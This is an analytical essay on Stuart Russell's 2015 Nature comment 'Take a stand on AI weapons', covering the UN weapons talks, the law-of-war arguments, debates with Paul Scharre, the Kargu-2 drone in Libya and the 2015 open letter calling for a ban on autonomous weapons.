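# Stuart Russell's "Take a stand on AI weapons" (Nature, 2015)

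## What is the article, and what led Russell to write it?

"Take a stand on AI weapons" is a comment of roughly 800 words by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Nature* published it on 28 May 2015 (volume 521, pages 415–416). In it, Russell told researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics that their professional societies had a duty to take a position on weapons that select and attack people without human intervention.

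Russell's comment was the first of four in a feature called "Ethics of artificial intelligence". Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, urged colleagues to keep talking to the public, even though frightening headlines had led some of them to stop. Russ Altman of Stanford University wanted the benefits of AI in medicine to reach people fairly. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University described robots that work alongside people and ask them for help. City A.M., a London business paper, gave Russell's comment the kind of headline Hauert worried about, putting humans "at the mercy of US killer robots".

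Russell wrote the leading textbook on AI with Peter Norvig of Google. For over ten years he had also worked on detecting secret nuclear explosions, which is how the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is verified. He therefore knew something about arms control when he took up the question of AI weapons, though he later said he had known very little about how diplomats argue.

### The weapons and the treaty

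Russell defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. They are called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) when the targets include people. His example was an armed quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, that searches a city for enemy combatants and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all their targeting decisions. A machine with little intelligence can still meet the definition if it selects and attacks targets on its own.

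This definition was not unusual. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates*, gave diplomats almost the same one that April, and the American delegation also excluded remotely piloted aircraft. But governments still had different weapons in mind. According to AAR Japan's *Report on Japan Visit* (2016), a Japanese official, Nagayoshi, told campaigners a year later that some countries meant armed drones with a human supervisor while others meant fully autonomous weapons, so they talked past each other.

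Governments were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. About 120 states belonged to it in 2015, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them. Russell cited this ban as a precedent in his comment, as did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots*. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, and they include all the states best placed to build autonomous weapons.

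The talks had also produced a slogan, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, proposed it to the first CCW meeting on the subject in 2014. In *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, Article 36 explains that it meant real human deliberation and control over each individual attack. Nobody had settled how much the person must know about the target, or how long before the strike the decision may be made. Campaigners saw requiring human control as another way to ban the weapons, so governments wary of a ban had reason to be wary of the slogan too. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, her record of the April 2015 meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called a prohibition a negative obligation and human control a positive one, with the same result.

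### From an email to Geneva

Russell writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that he became involved in February 2013 through an email from Human Rights Watch, on whose Northern California committee he sat. The organisation wanted his support for a new campaign against killer robots, and raised the possibility that such machines would shoot children who were playing with toy guns. Russell was puzzled at first, since Human Rights Watch had always investigated atrocities by humans. He replied that computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct, something like "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." He looked to his own profession again in the 2015 *Nature* comment, where he addressed the professional societies.

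The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in April 2013. In May, a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on building autonomous weapons. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) credits the report with triggering the international debate. The CCW's members agreed in November 2013 to take up the subject. Their first meeting of experts, on 13–16 May 2014, drew delegates from 87 countries, which the UN office that serviced it said was a record for such a meeting, according to the Campaign's *Report on Activities* (2014). No country vigorously defended the weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke of their desirability, and the meeting produced no agreed document. In November 2014 the members agreed to meet again. Two months later, Stephen Goose of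 Human Rights Watch made the case for a ban to AI researchers in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

The next meeting of experts ran from 13 to 17 April 2015, and its organisers invited Russell to speak. It was the second such meeting under the CCW, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the third for April 2016. Russell's comment calls the 2015 meeting the "third major meeting", perhaps because he was counting one of the treaty's annual meetings, but the discrepancy doesn't affect his argument.

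### Russell's talk

Russell spoke on the first afternoon, in a session on technical issues. The two useful accounts of his talk are his own essay, written years later, and Mark Gubrud's 2015 piece in The New Atlantis. Gubrud attended as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the campaign, and he clearly enjoyed the talk.

Russell says he had three jobs: to clarify what "autonomy" means, to judge whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and to weigh the arguments for and against them. He explained autonomy, which requires neither malice nor self-awareness, with the example of a chess program. A programmer writes the program and presses "start" but does not choose its moves. The program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and selects on its own which pieces to take. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on its camera images, which its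 operator cannot know at launch.

Russell thought the campaigners underestimated how soon the weapons could be built. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were saying that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. His colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. Russell thought all the parts already existed: small aircraft that could fly in formation through windows, self-driving car software that tracked people and vehicles, the tactical decision-making AI systems showed in video games, and explosives light enough to carry. He adds in the essay that a weapon is in one way easier to build than a self-driving car. The car must not make mistakes, whereas an army can accept a weapon that works 80% of the time and send three to improve the odds. If the failures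 are independent, at least one of the three succeeds 99.2% of the time. This calculation covers only missed targets, and sending three weapons increases the harm if they fail by killing the wrong people.

Gubrud's report describes Russell's presentation in more detail. Russell told the diplomats that machines had matched humans at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and had surpassed them at flying aircraft. With fast cameras, he said, they could do so in milliseconds. He played a clip of small quadcopters building a structure together. He then complained that so many articles on the subject show the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films, which would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon make. He said a small drone would aim for the eyes, or use a gram of shaped explosive to pierce the skull.

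Sorting pictures into a thousand categories is much easier than telling combatants from civilians, and Russell conceded that in 2015 AI probably could not beat humans at recognising legitimate targets. But he worried more about where the technology was heading than about its accuracy. He criticised the whole discussion for considering only whether the next few weapons would be acceptable. He wanted delegates to ask "what is the end point of the arms race" and whether humanity would want to reach it. He said that physics, not AI, would limit what these weapons could do.

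In the essay, Russell explains that he appealed to governments' self-interest because he doubted that moral appeals would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals. He writes that cheap autonomous weapons can attack by the million because they need no supervisor, which would make them weapons of mass destruction that many buyers could afford. It is hard to tell how much of this he said on the day. Some of it may be later thinking, since the essay mentions three grams of explosive, while Gubrud, writing that week, mentions one.

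Paul Scharre, who spoke in the same session, had helped to write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons and now worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), published by CNAS, agrees with Russell's text on more than one might expect. Like Russell, Scharre used a chess computer to show that a weapon can choose targets without being self-aware. He separated three things that people confuse when they talk about "autonomy": how far a human can intervene, how intelligent the machine is, and which task it performs. He thought the task mattered most, since a toaster and a landmine are both simple automatic devices but do very different things.

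Scharre disagreed with Russell about where the weapons would appear. He argued that militaries would more likely start under the sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace, because it is so hard to tell combatants from civilians on the ground. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could fire on incoming rockets and missiles by themselves under human supervision. Armies might want to go further to gain speed, to keep unmanned vehicles fighting when an enemy jams their communications, or because they fear that others will get there first. He stressed the danger of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to wipe out nearly a tenth of the market's value in minutes. As a remedy, he proposed that countries develop "rules of the road". Gubrud asked from the floor whether talks on such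 rules would do as much to legalise killer robots as to make them safe.

According to Wareham's notes, Russell told delegates that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and need not delay an agreement. He said that inspectors should be able to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control, and that a ban would not hinder useful AI. Asked where AI researchers stood, he said they were in the process of taking a position, and that silence would put their reputation at risk. Russell found himself "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military lead.

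Russell reused much of the talk in the comment published six weeks later, including the claim that the components exist and only need combining, the limits set by physics, the one-gram charge, and the question about the end point. He left out the chess program, the *Terminator*, and the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". The biggest change was in the audience. His appeal to fellow researchers, an aside when he spoke to diplomats in Geneva, became the conclusion of the *Nature* comment.

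### What the states had said

In the comment, Russell also briefly described where governments stood, correctly noting that several countries had pressed for an immediate ban. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated earlier calls for one, and by Wareham's count Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them that week.

Russell quoted Germany as refusing to accept that an autonomous system alone should take "the decision over life and death". On the last day of the meeting, the German delegation used nearly the same words but added "without any possibility for a human intervention". With that addition, the statement does not rule out a weapon that picks its own targets while a person watches and can call it off. Germany did rule out developing or acquiring lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but it asked for a formal group of experts to work on transparency.

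The quotation from Japan, which had no plan to build robots without human control that "may be capable of committing murder", fits the record well. Nagayoshi used the murder phrase again in 2016, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) later repeated the substance. But the statement was about Japan's own plans. Canada, France and the United Kingdom said much the same about theirs, and none of the four countries supported a ban or any other new law. Because the German and Japanese lines come straight after the call for a ban, a reader could easily assume that both countries supported it.

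Russell describes the positions of the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel less precisely. He called them the leaders in the technology and wrote that they thought a treaty unnecessary because their internal weapons reviews already ensured compliance with international law. This fits the British position best. The British said existing law was enough and that they were "not convinced" of the value of more law. But they also said they had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons and saw no "utility" in them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015).

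The United States took a different position. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015) told the delegates that it was "premature" to decide where the talks should lead and that Pentagon policy "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons. By the end of the week, his delegation was proposing a document on weapons reviews as an interim step before further talks. Israel asked for "an open mind" about weapons that might even improve compliance with the laws of war, and said that the humans who develop and use them must answer for their legality. All three countries were unenthusiastic about a treaty, so Russell was right about their general position. But he attributed one shared reason to them when they had offered several, and he left out that only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring the weapons.

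Russell's most generous reading was that almost all the treaty's members agreed on the need for meaningful human control. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, Wareham counted 18 that expressed interest in the concept. France found it "too vague", India's doubts had "deepened" since the year before, and Pakistan, which wanted a ban, was "equally confused" by it. The United States preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment". UNA-UK, a British member of the campaign, complained that the British government's opening statement had not endorsed the principle. China warned against assuming that countries that had kept quiet were in favour. Most governments did want humans to keep some kind of control, and the Red Cross heard "broad agreement" on that. There was much less agreement on the phrase itself, which Russell partly acknowledged by adding that the meaning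 of "meaningful" was still open.

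## What does the article argue, and how well has it held up?

In the comment, Russell reasoned from what machines could do in 2015 to what they would become if nobody restrained them. His argument has four premises:

1. The parts of a lethal autonomous weapon already exist, so armies could deploy such weapons within years, not decades.
2. The law of war calls for judgements that the AI systems of the day could hardly make, if at all.
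3. Without a treaty there will be an arms race, and physics will limit the weapons more than AI will. People should therefore expect small machines in the millions, with no defence against them.
4. This end point matters more than anything else in the debate, including the claim that accurate weapons would spare civilians.

Russell forecast that small weapons would be deployed in the millions and concluded that this is "not a desirable future". The conclusion depends mostly on that forecast. Someone who expects machines to obey the law of war perfectly one day can still accept the conclusion, but it is much harder to accept for someone who doubts that anybody will build the weapons in such numbers.

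### Parts that "just need to be combined"

Russell wrote that existing components could provide physical platforms, perception, motor control, navigation, mapping, tactical decisions and long-term planning. As an example, he said that self-driving car technology combined with DQN, a game-playing program from the London company DeepMind, "could support urban search-and-destroy missions".

DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. At each step it estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually bring, and chose the move with the highest estimate. It reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. But it scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. DQN was therefore decent evidence that AI could handle quick tactical control, but not that it could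 plan far ahead.

Russell also pointed to two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which he thought foreshadowed planned uses of the weapons. One, Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), set out to make small aircraft that could search buildings without remote control, according to DARPA's *Zoom in, Zoom out* (2014). It succeeded, and DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes tests in a mock town in Georgia. A quadcopter from the University of Pennsylvania flew through a second-storey window with inches to spare, looked for open rooms along a hallway, went down a stairwell and left by the door. An aircraft from MIT and Draper Laboratory identified cars around the town and marked them on a map. But Russell had written of "tiny" rotorcraft, and the programme's quadcopters weighed about five pounds. The leader of the Pennsylvania team still saw a palm-sized version as a future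 step. DARPA presented the aircraft as tools for scouting and for finding earthquake survivors.

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was closer to a weapon. Russell quoted its aim of carrying out every step of a strike while jamming cut the aircraft off from their commander. DARPA wanted the aircraft to follow established rules of engagement under "the supervision of a single human mission commander", according to GovConWire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. After receiving objectives from a commander and then losing communications and GPS, they found and engaged both planned and unexpected targets.

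The air defences in those tests were simulated. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, the targets were virtual too, according to DARPA (2019), and the aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those due to get the software. The Navy's air command then took over CODE. Both programmes support Russell's claims about the technology, but neither publicly demonstrated a machine that selects and attacks people. FLA's aircraft found rooms and cars, and DARPA intended CODE for mobile targets on land and at sea.

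Russell's colleagues had estimated that the weapons were 18 months away, while the campaigners had said 20 to 30 years. Two years later, Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the weapons needed good engineering but no research breakthrough. He said his team could, in a few months, make a quadcopter that flew into a building, recognised a particular person and gave them a rose. He thought a wartime crash programme might mass-produce a weapon in under two years.

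By then the Turkish company STM had released the Kargu, a quadcopter that dives into its target. Russell told a House of Lords committee that STM had originally advertised autonomous hits on human targets, and that he had kept a copy of the advertisements (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Yet he recalls in *Issues in Science and Technology* that in November 2017 the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told him such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

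If the advertisements were accurate, the "18 months" estimate was off by less than a year. But a company can advertise a capability that its product lacks, and Russell told the Lords that most people in AI were surprised by how slowly armies had moved. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, went from poorly understood physics to a bomb in about two years. Russell attributed the delay partly to officials' fear of breaking the law of war.

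### From Libya to the exercises of 2026

In 2021 many news outlets reported that a Kargu-2 drone might have attacked people in Libya without human control. Their source was one paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) about a 2020 offensive by the Tripoli government against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The Panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It also wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

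This establishes less than the headlines suggested. The Panel did list the Kargu-2 among the Turkish transfers that broke the UN arms embargo, and Turkish military sources confirmed to Al-Monitor (2021) that the drone had been used in Libya. But the "or" in the Panel's wording leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and a weapon able to work without a link to its operator may still have had one at the time. The Panel also did not say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. Even a careful article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, said that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", although in the Panel's text those casualties are anti-aircraft missile systems.

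The Turkish sources denied that the drones had selected their own targets. STM's chief executive spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. The old advertisements show that STM offered autonomous targeting, but not that anyone used it in Libya. Russell went beyond the evidence when he wrote in his essay that Kargus had "autonomously" hunted down the fighters, since the Panel's words were "hunted down and remotely engaged". Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that outsiders may never know which happened, because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or a program is choosing its targets.

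The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is easier to understand if we distinguish AI-assisted targeting from weapons that select people themselves. In AI-assisted targeting, a person chooses the target and software helps to find or follow it. Choussat (2026) argues that miniature autonomous weapons are about to arrive and notes that machines able to track people are already at the front, but his examples are reconnaissance drones and Russia's V2U, which he calls semiautonomous.

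The claims of full autonomy come from demonstrations. STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargus split up on their own, three diving at a mock vehicle and three at a group standing in for soldiers. A year later, STM (2026) announced the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargus with live ammunition at a Turkish military exercise. None of this shows that a weapon has chosen and killed a person in battle. Russell claimed only that deployment would be feasible within years, "practically if not legally", and he was right about the practical feasibility.

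### What the law of war asks

Russell named three legal tests that any attack must pass. Military necessity allows only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. Distinction, which he called discrimination, requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Russell wrote that these are subjective judgements that are "difficult or impossible for current AI systems to satisfy".

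He mistakenly credited all three to "the 1949 Geneva Convention". The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mostly protect people who are wounded, captured or under occupation. States codified distinction and proportionality in 1977, in Additional Protocol I (articles 48, 51 and 57). Nearly every state has joined the 1949 Conventions, but the United States and Israel have never ratified the Protocol. The two rules still bind both countries as customary law, so the mistake matters little.

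Russell also dated the Martens Clause to 1977, when the Protocol repeated it, but it first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land war. He described it as a ban on weapons that violate the principles of humanity and public conscience. The text is less definite. It keeps people under the protection of those principles where no treaty rule applies, and lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to outlaw a weapon.

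Russell's main legal claim does not depend on the dates, and he later narrowed it. In *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (2019), he told the Dutch parliament that machines could probably distinguish fighters from civilians in most situations, though not perfectly. He still thought they could not judge necessity and proportionality. A person would have to settle both in advance for every attack the weapon might make on its mission, which would limit the missions anyone could lawfully start.

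Russell explained to the House of Lords that judgements of necessity and proportionality depend on the wider military situation, so it is hard to see how a laboratory could test them. Distinction, the ability to tell combatants from civilians, is easier to test, but opponents can exploit weaknesses in the recognition software. For example, researchers put faint markings on a small plastic turtle that led a recognition program to classify it as a rifle.

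The legal premise adds surprisingly little to the case for a treaty, because using a weapon that cannot pass the tests is already illegal. This is roughly why the British government saw no need for new law. Russell replied that by this reasoning the world needs no new arms-control treaties at all. That is fair, but the case for a ban then has to rest on something else. He was also writing about "current" systems, and his own change of mind about distinction shows how quickly that part of the argument can become outdated.

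### Small weapons in the millions

Russell's "overriding concern" was where the technology would probably end up. He expected range, speed and payload to limit the weapons more than any weakness in their software. Smaller aircraft manoeuvre better and are harder to hit, but they have a shorter range and must still carry something lethal. Even within those limits, he foresaw millions of machines that would leave people "utterly defenceless".

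Russell later told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the work as often as the hardware allows, and he thought killing would scale in the same way. In the Dutch remarks, he estimated that two or three people could send out a million weapons that would otherwise need two or three million operators. He thought that, as weapons of mass destruction, they would be more useful to an attacker than nuclear bombs because they could target one group of people and leave the buildings standing. An attack could also grow from 100 deaths to 100,000 without crossing any obvious threshold.

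Russell called this scalability an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Autonomy does remove the need for an operator for each weapon, but it doesn't guarantee that the weapons will be cheap or that any government will buy a million of them.

Russell's most striking figure is that a regular shipping container could hold a million of these weapons. A 40-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, which leaves about 67 cubic centimetres for each weapon, or a cube roughly four centimetres wide. A million very small machines could therefore fit by volume alone. This calculation leaves out weight, packaging, how to launch a million aircraft, how far such small ones could fly, and how many would fail. The machines on sale are much bigger. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell compared the Kargu to a football.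 If he meant a soccer ball, the container would hold about 6,000 machines of that size.

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, turned the argument into a short film, *Slaughterbots*. In it, a company boss shows off a tiny drone that recognises a person's face and kills them, and unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones against members of Congress and students. Paul Scharre, who had spoken in the same session as Russell in Geneva, called the film "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought it worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument.

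Scharre accepted that the technology existed, but the film also took other things for granted. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article that itself opposes a ban, quotes the four assumptions he disputed:

- Governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences exist.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists.
- Terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

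He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark wrote a point-by-point reply. Russell had already told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence. He said the Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and that defensive swarms would have to be stationed almost everywhere an attack might come.

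The two men disagree less about terrorists than the exchange suggests. Both think that nobody can stop people from converting a few hobby drones into weapons. Russell adds that a small group would do better to pilot them by hand. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he identified mass production as the barrier to obtaining swarms, and he wanted a treaty with inspections to keep that barrier in place. He thought that without such a treaty, swarms could become as easy to obtain as assault rifles.

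The main remaining question is what governments will do. Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people who agree about what is feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because politics and institutions matter as much as engineering. He also cited a then-recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted larger and more autonomous attacks by armed groups, but thought they were unlikely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He expected spending on defences to rise with the threat.

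The drone numbers so far support Scharre's view. STM presented its 20 Kargus as a world first, which is far fewer than a million, and the million-drone swarm Kallenborn spoke of in 2021 came from early modelling at the US Naval Postgraduate School. But armies may want autonomous weapons for ordinary military reasons, and Scharre later told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that those incentives made a total ban unrealistic. Military orders could bring prices down even if no government set out to build a weapon of mass destruction.

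The article's claim that AI weapons will leave humans "utterly defenceless" was too strong, and Russell seems to have softened it. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he imagined defences using electromagnetic weapons and clouds of counter-drones, and in 2019 he urged the Dutch parliament to make such defences a high priority. When asked whether anything would work against millions of these weapons, he said, "I feel like we don't want to find out."

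### Sparing civilians

The comment gives one sentence to the best argument for the weapons, that they might be selective enough to reduce civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has developed this argument most fully. He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed, and that it does not take revenge. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each intended attack against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks any that would break them.

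Arkin compares robots with how soldiers actually behave, which is often badly. Christof Heyns noted in his 2013 report that if robots did comply with the laws of war better than people, armies might even have a duty to use them. However, Arkin's "governor", the software meant to block unlawful attacks, needs accurate information to work. It has to determine whether the person in view is a civilian and weigh proportionality, which Russell thinks machines cannot do.

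Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch objected on moral grounds to giving a machine the power to decide that a person dies, however accurate the machine is. His organisation also feared the loss of human compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. Arkin could answer that hatred and panic sometimes make soldiers kill civilians. That is a good answer about compassion, but it doesn't address Goose's objection to letting a machine make the decision.

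Russell mentioned human dignity in the comment, but when he later answered the argument that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths, he focused on how people would use them. The argument assumes that armies would use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more parties used them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even if each attack were more accurate. For example, if each attack killed half as many civilians but there were three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

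In evidence to the Lords, Russell criticised the "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side will have the weapons. The common argument that autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of harm's way holds only until the enemy has them too. He thought piloted drones in Ukraine were probably already raising casualties among soldiers. Kallenborn pointed out that even a very low error rate produces many errors across 10,000 drones, and that if the drones share information, one drone's error can spread to all of them.

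Russell came to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by stressing accidental targeting, with examples such as the children with toy guns. He thought both sides paid too much attention to accuracy. Engineers can improve it, and a weapon that recognises people more reliably is also better at hunting down the members of one ethnic group. But his own argument is harder to check than Arkin's, because it depends on a forecast of who will buy the weapons and what they will do with them, whereas engineers can at least partly test a weapon's accuracy before a war.

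## How did the article feed into the 2015 open letter, and what came of the campaign?

On 28 July 2015, two months after the comment appeared, Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the Australian institute NICTA, presented an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. They presented it in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings.

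Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that after Geneva the treaty's supporters in AI saw that they would need "more than PowerPoint presentations" to win the argument. A long list of names would also show the diplomats where AI researchers stood. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he and his colleagues wanted to "help move the UN talks along". CCW members were due to decide on 13 November whether to continue the talks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

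Communications of the ACM named Russell as one of the letter's primary authors. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, "helped organize" it. According to the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the institute hosted the letter and checked the signatures, and Walsh dealt with the press. It is unclear from these accounts who drafted which sentence.

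### The two texts side by side

Much of the letter's first paragraph comes from Russell's comment, with small edits. He had written in *Nature* that autonomous weapons were "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades", and that people had described them as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Both statements appear in the letter almost unchanged, except that "technologies" became "Artificial Intelligence (AI) technology". The letter also kept his definition of the weapons and his exclusion of cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

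The example changed more. Russell's armed quadcopters searched a city for enemy combatants, while those in the letter search for "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria", who could be anyone. Russell's version suggests a military weapon that might hit civilians by mistake. The letter's wording also covers a weapon used to kill members of one ethnic group deliberately, which is one of the uses the signatories warned about.

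The letter's signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and the letter does not use Russell's term "lethal". The two words don't cover the same weapons. A missile that hunts for enemy radars is offensive but isn't aimed at people, while the owner of a sentry gun that shoots intruders at a border would call it defensive. Smart anti-missile missiles are an easier case. Russell told Communications of the ACM that nobody was discussing a ban on them because "they don't kill anyone".

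In the comment, Russell reasoned from physics that autonomous weapons would end up as millions of tiny machines that would leave people without a defence. In the open letter, this became an economic argument about an arms race. If any major military power pushed ahead, the signatories wrote, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons need no rare materials, they argued, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would in time reach the black market and the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords.

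This version is easier to defend in one respect, because cheap and common weapons can do enormous harm without swarms of a million or the failure of every defence. Unlike the comment's version, though, it depends on governments losing control of what they build.

The open letter left out almost all of the article's discussion of the law of war, but this did little to weaken the case for a treaty. The letter contains nothing about necessity, distinction, proportionality or the Martens Clause. It also doesn't mention the United Nations, although its organisers had the UN talks in mind.

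The biggest difference between the two texts is what readers were meant to do. Russell ended the comment by calling for debates at scientific meetings, study by ethics committees, position papers, and votes by the members of professional societies. He made his own opinion plain, but the process he proposed could have led to a decision against it. The letter gave researchers a conclusion to sign. Both texts mention chemists and biologists. Russell cited them as professions that had taken a position, to argue that AI researchers must take one too. The letter describes them as having no interest in building terrible weapons, and the signatories add that AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash against it.

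The wording of the comment and the letter overlaps too closely to be a coincidence. Russell helped write both texts and reused his own sentences. The overlap doesn't show that the comment brought the letter about, or that the signatories had read the comment. Both texts drew on the talk in Geneva, and Russell's later essay goes straight from that meeting to the letter without mentioning *Nature*. He and his allies might well have launched the letter even if *Nature* had printed nothing. As far as anyone can show, the comment's only contribution to the letter was a definition and an opening that were already in print.

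### The signatures

On the eve of the launch, Communications of the ACM reported more than 1,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. The later counts are:

- 29 July 2015: over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others, according to Tegmark.
- 15 January 2016: 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, according to Stop Killer Robots.
- Spring 2022: 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, according to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology.

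Almost two thirds of the researchers Russell counted in 2022 had signed within six months of the letter's launch. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page listed 34,378 signatures.

Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the first signatories. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of DeepMind, signed along with 21 of its engineers and scientists. DeepMind had made DQN, one of Russell's examples in the comment. Russell calls the signatories "almost the entire leadership of the field", which is probably a fair description of who signed. The signatures are weaker evidence of what most researchers thought, because nobody counted the people who saw the letter and declined to sign. A society ballot of the kind Russell had proposed would have measured opinion among researchers who didn't sign as well as those who did.

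The press paid more attention to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak than to the roboticists. Still, the publicity won at least one unlikely ally, the Financial Times, which supported a ban and called the weapons "a nightmare the world has no cause to invent".

Russell told Communications of the ACM that the letter urged a ban and bound its signatories to nothing beyond that, so they remained free to work on weapons. He thought a researcher could consistently support a treaty while developing AI weapons, for example to defend a country against unprovoked AI attacks by a numerically superior enemy. This position is coherent, just as a government can negotiate disarmament while keeping its arsenal. The count of 4,667 signatures therefore doesn't show how many signatories would refuse to build the weapons. A 2018 pledge asked for more than support for a ban.

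### Can anyone define "autonomous"?

In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an editorial for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi sympathised with the letter but thought its central concept "intrinsically vague". He used the example of *The Terminator*, in which the defence network Skynet chooses Sarah Connor as a target and sends a robot to kill her. Because the robot does not choose its target, by Vardi's reasoning it is not autonomous and is instead a "fire-and-forget" weapon, one that needs no guidance after launch.

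Vardi's Terminator example is less damaging than it looks, because the Terminator matches the letter's description of an autonomous weapon rather well. It searches for people who meet a pre-defined criterion. In the film, it has a name and a city, and it kills two other women called Sarah Connor before it finds the right one. Vardi has a better point about real armies, where a lethal action results from many decisions, some by people and some by machines. It can be nearly impossible to say which of them was the decision to kill, and a ban on machines making that decision needs to address this problem.

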